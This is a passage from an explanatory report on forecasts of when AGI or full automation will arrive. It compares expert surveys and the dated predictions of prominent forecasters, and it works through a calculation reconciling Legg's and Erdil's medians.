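The gap makes little sense because an occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task in 2042, they should be able to do every occupation by then too. The review suggests that the later date also requires companies to adopt the technology, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both questions as being about when automation becomes feasible. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. When people read "occupation", they may picture, perhaps, a surgeon or a teacher instead of a list of tasks.

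AI Impacts also varied the form of the question in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), asking some respondents for a year at a fixed probability and others for a probability by a fixed year. Combining the answers to both forms and for both types of automation gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This wide range represents the answers much better than either median does.

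Opinion may have moved a long way by October 2026, when Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 researchers. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent said AGI already exists and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have said this while also saying that AGI exists or will within five years. The sample is small, and the definition is easier to meet than "every task", so the two surveys can't be compared directly.

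### Where prominent forecasters stand

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Late 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that can replace human programmers at an AI company | 2028 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Long-standing | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Long-standing | Singularity, as a merger of people with AI | 2045 |
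| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that Hassabis had predicted AGI within five years. In February 2026, Hassabis still described it as years away, which is consistent with that prediction. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, expected people to stay more efficient than AI at its games. When that forecast failed, it still declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

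Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has changed his mind the most. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows* quotes his new view that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* gives his date for every other field as 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so it isn't separate evidence for anyone who has already taken the mathematical results into account.

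Erdil, who helped produce the estimates of research returns for Stockfish, has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about three decades away. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he admits that he was too pessimistic about mathematics and revenue. He had thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade, then moved the date up to 2028 or 2029. Anthropic was already in that range by September 2026, so his revised forecast was also too cautious.

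Financial interests are a reason for caution, but they don't show which way a forecast is wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, and investors may pay more for a company that seems close to AGI, but he also sees models that outsiders don't. Erdil co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, yet his dates are later than most in the table. Field and colleagues found that academics are more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, but academics have professional interests too.

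A forecaster's response to a missed prediction can be revealing. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the prediction. Zvi still counts it as wrong. Anthropic reported that AI wrote "more than 80 per cent" of its merged code in May 2026, so even Amodei's narrower claim is uncertain.

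Few forecasts directly address how fast progress would become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon progress at triple the normal pace, fitting six years of progress into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters 8 per cent. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. That makes 8 per cent look low, though METR studied one company and used a different measure.

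Forecasters expect much less change in the wider economy. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement summarises a study that put three scenarios for 2030 to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even in the scenario with rapid AI progress, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year. Most respondents evidently don't think very capable AI would quickly lead to a singularity.

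### Comparing Legg's 2028 with Erdil's 2040

Legg's and Erdil's forecasts are twelve years apart, but they are for different events. Legg means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Erdil means AI that can take over all work, which is much harder, especially if that includes physical jobs.

Erdil's other forecast helps to separate his real disagreement with Legg from their differences in definition. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Such an AI would almost certainly count as minimal AGI, which could also arrive without an explosion. Erdil's chance of minimal AGI before 2029 should therefore be at least 20 per cent, compared with Legg's 50 per cent.

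To turn this into years, assume that the chance of minimal AGI arriving is the same every year from now on. If there is a 20 per cent chance over the next two years, the time $t$ until the chance reaches 50 per cent is:

$$1-0.8^{\,t/2}=0.5,\qquad t=2\times\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}\approx 6.2\text{ years}$$

This puts Erdil's median for minimal AGI in early 2033, about four years after Legg's. The other eight years of the apparent gap come from the difference between minimal AGI and full automation. If Erdil's chance of minimal AGI before 2029 were 30 per cent, his median would be late 2030, and he and Legg would really disagree by only about two years.

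The assumption of a constant yearly chance could be wrong. Erdil may think an explosion will happen either soon or not for a long time, in which case his median for minimal AGI would be later than 2033. His median can't be later than 2040, because AI that could do all work could also do the tasks in Legg's definition. Legg's forecast is also about a year older, so he might give a different date today.
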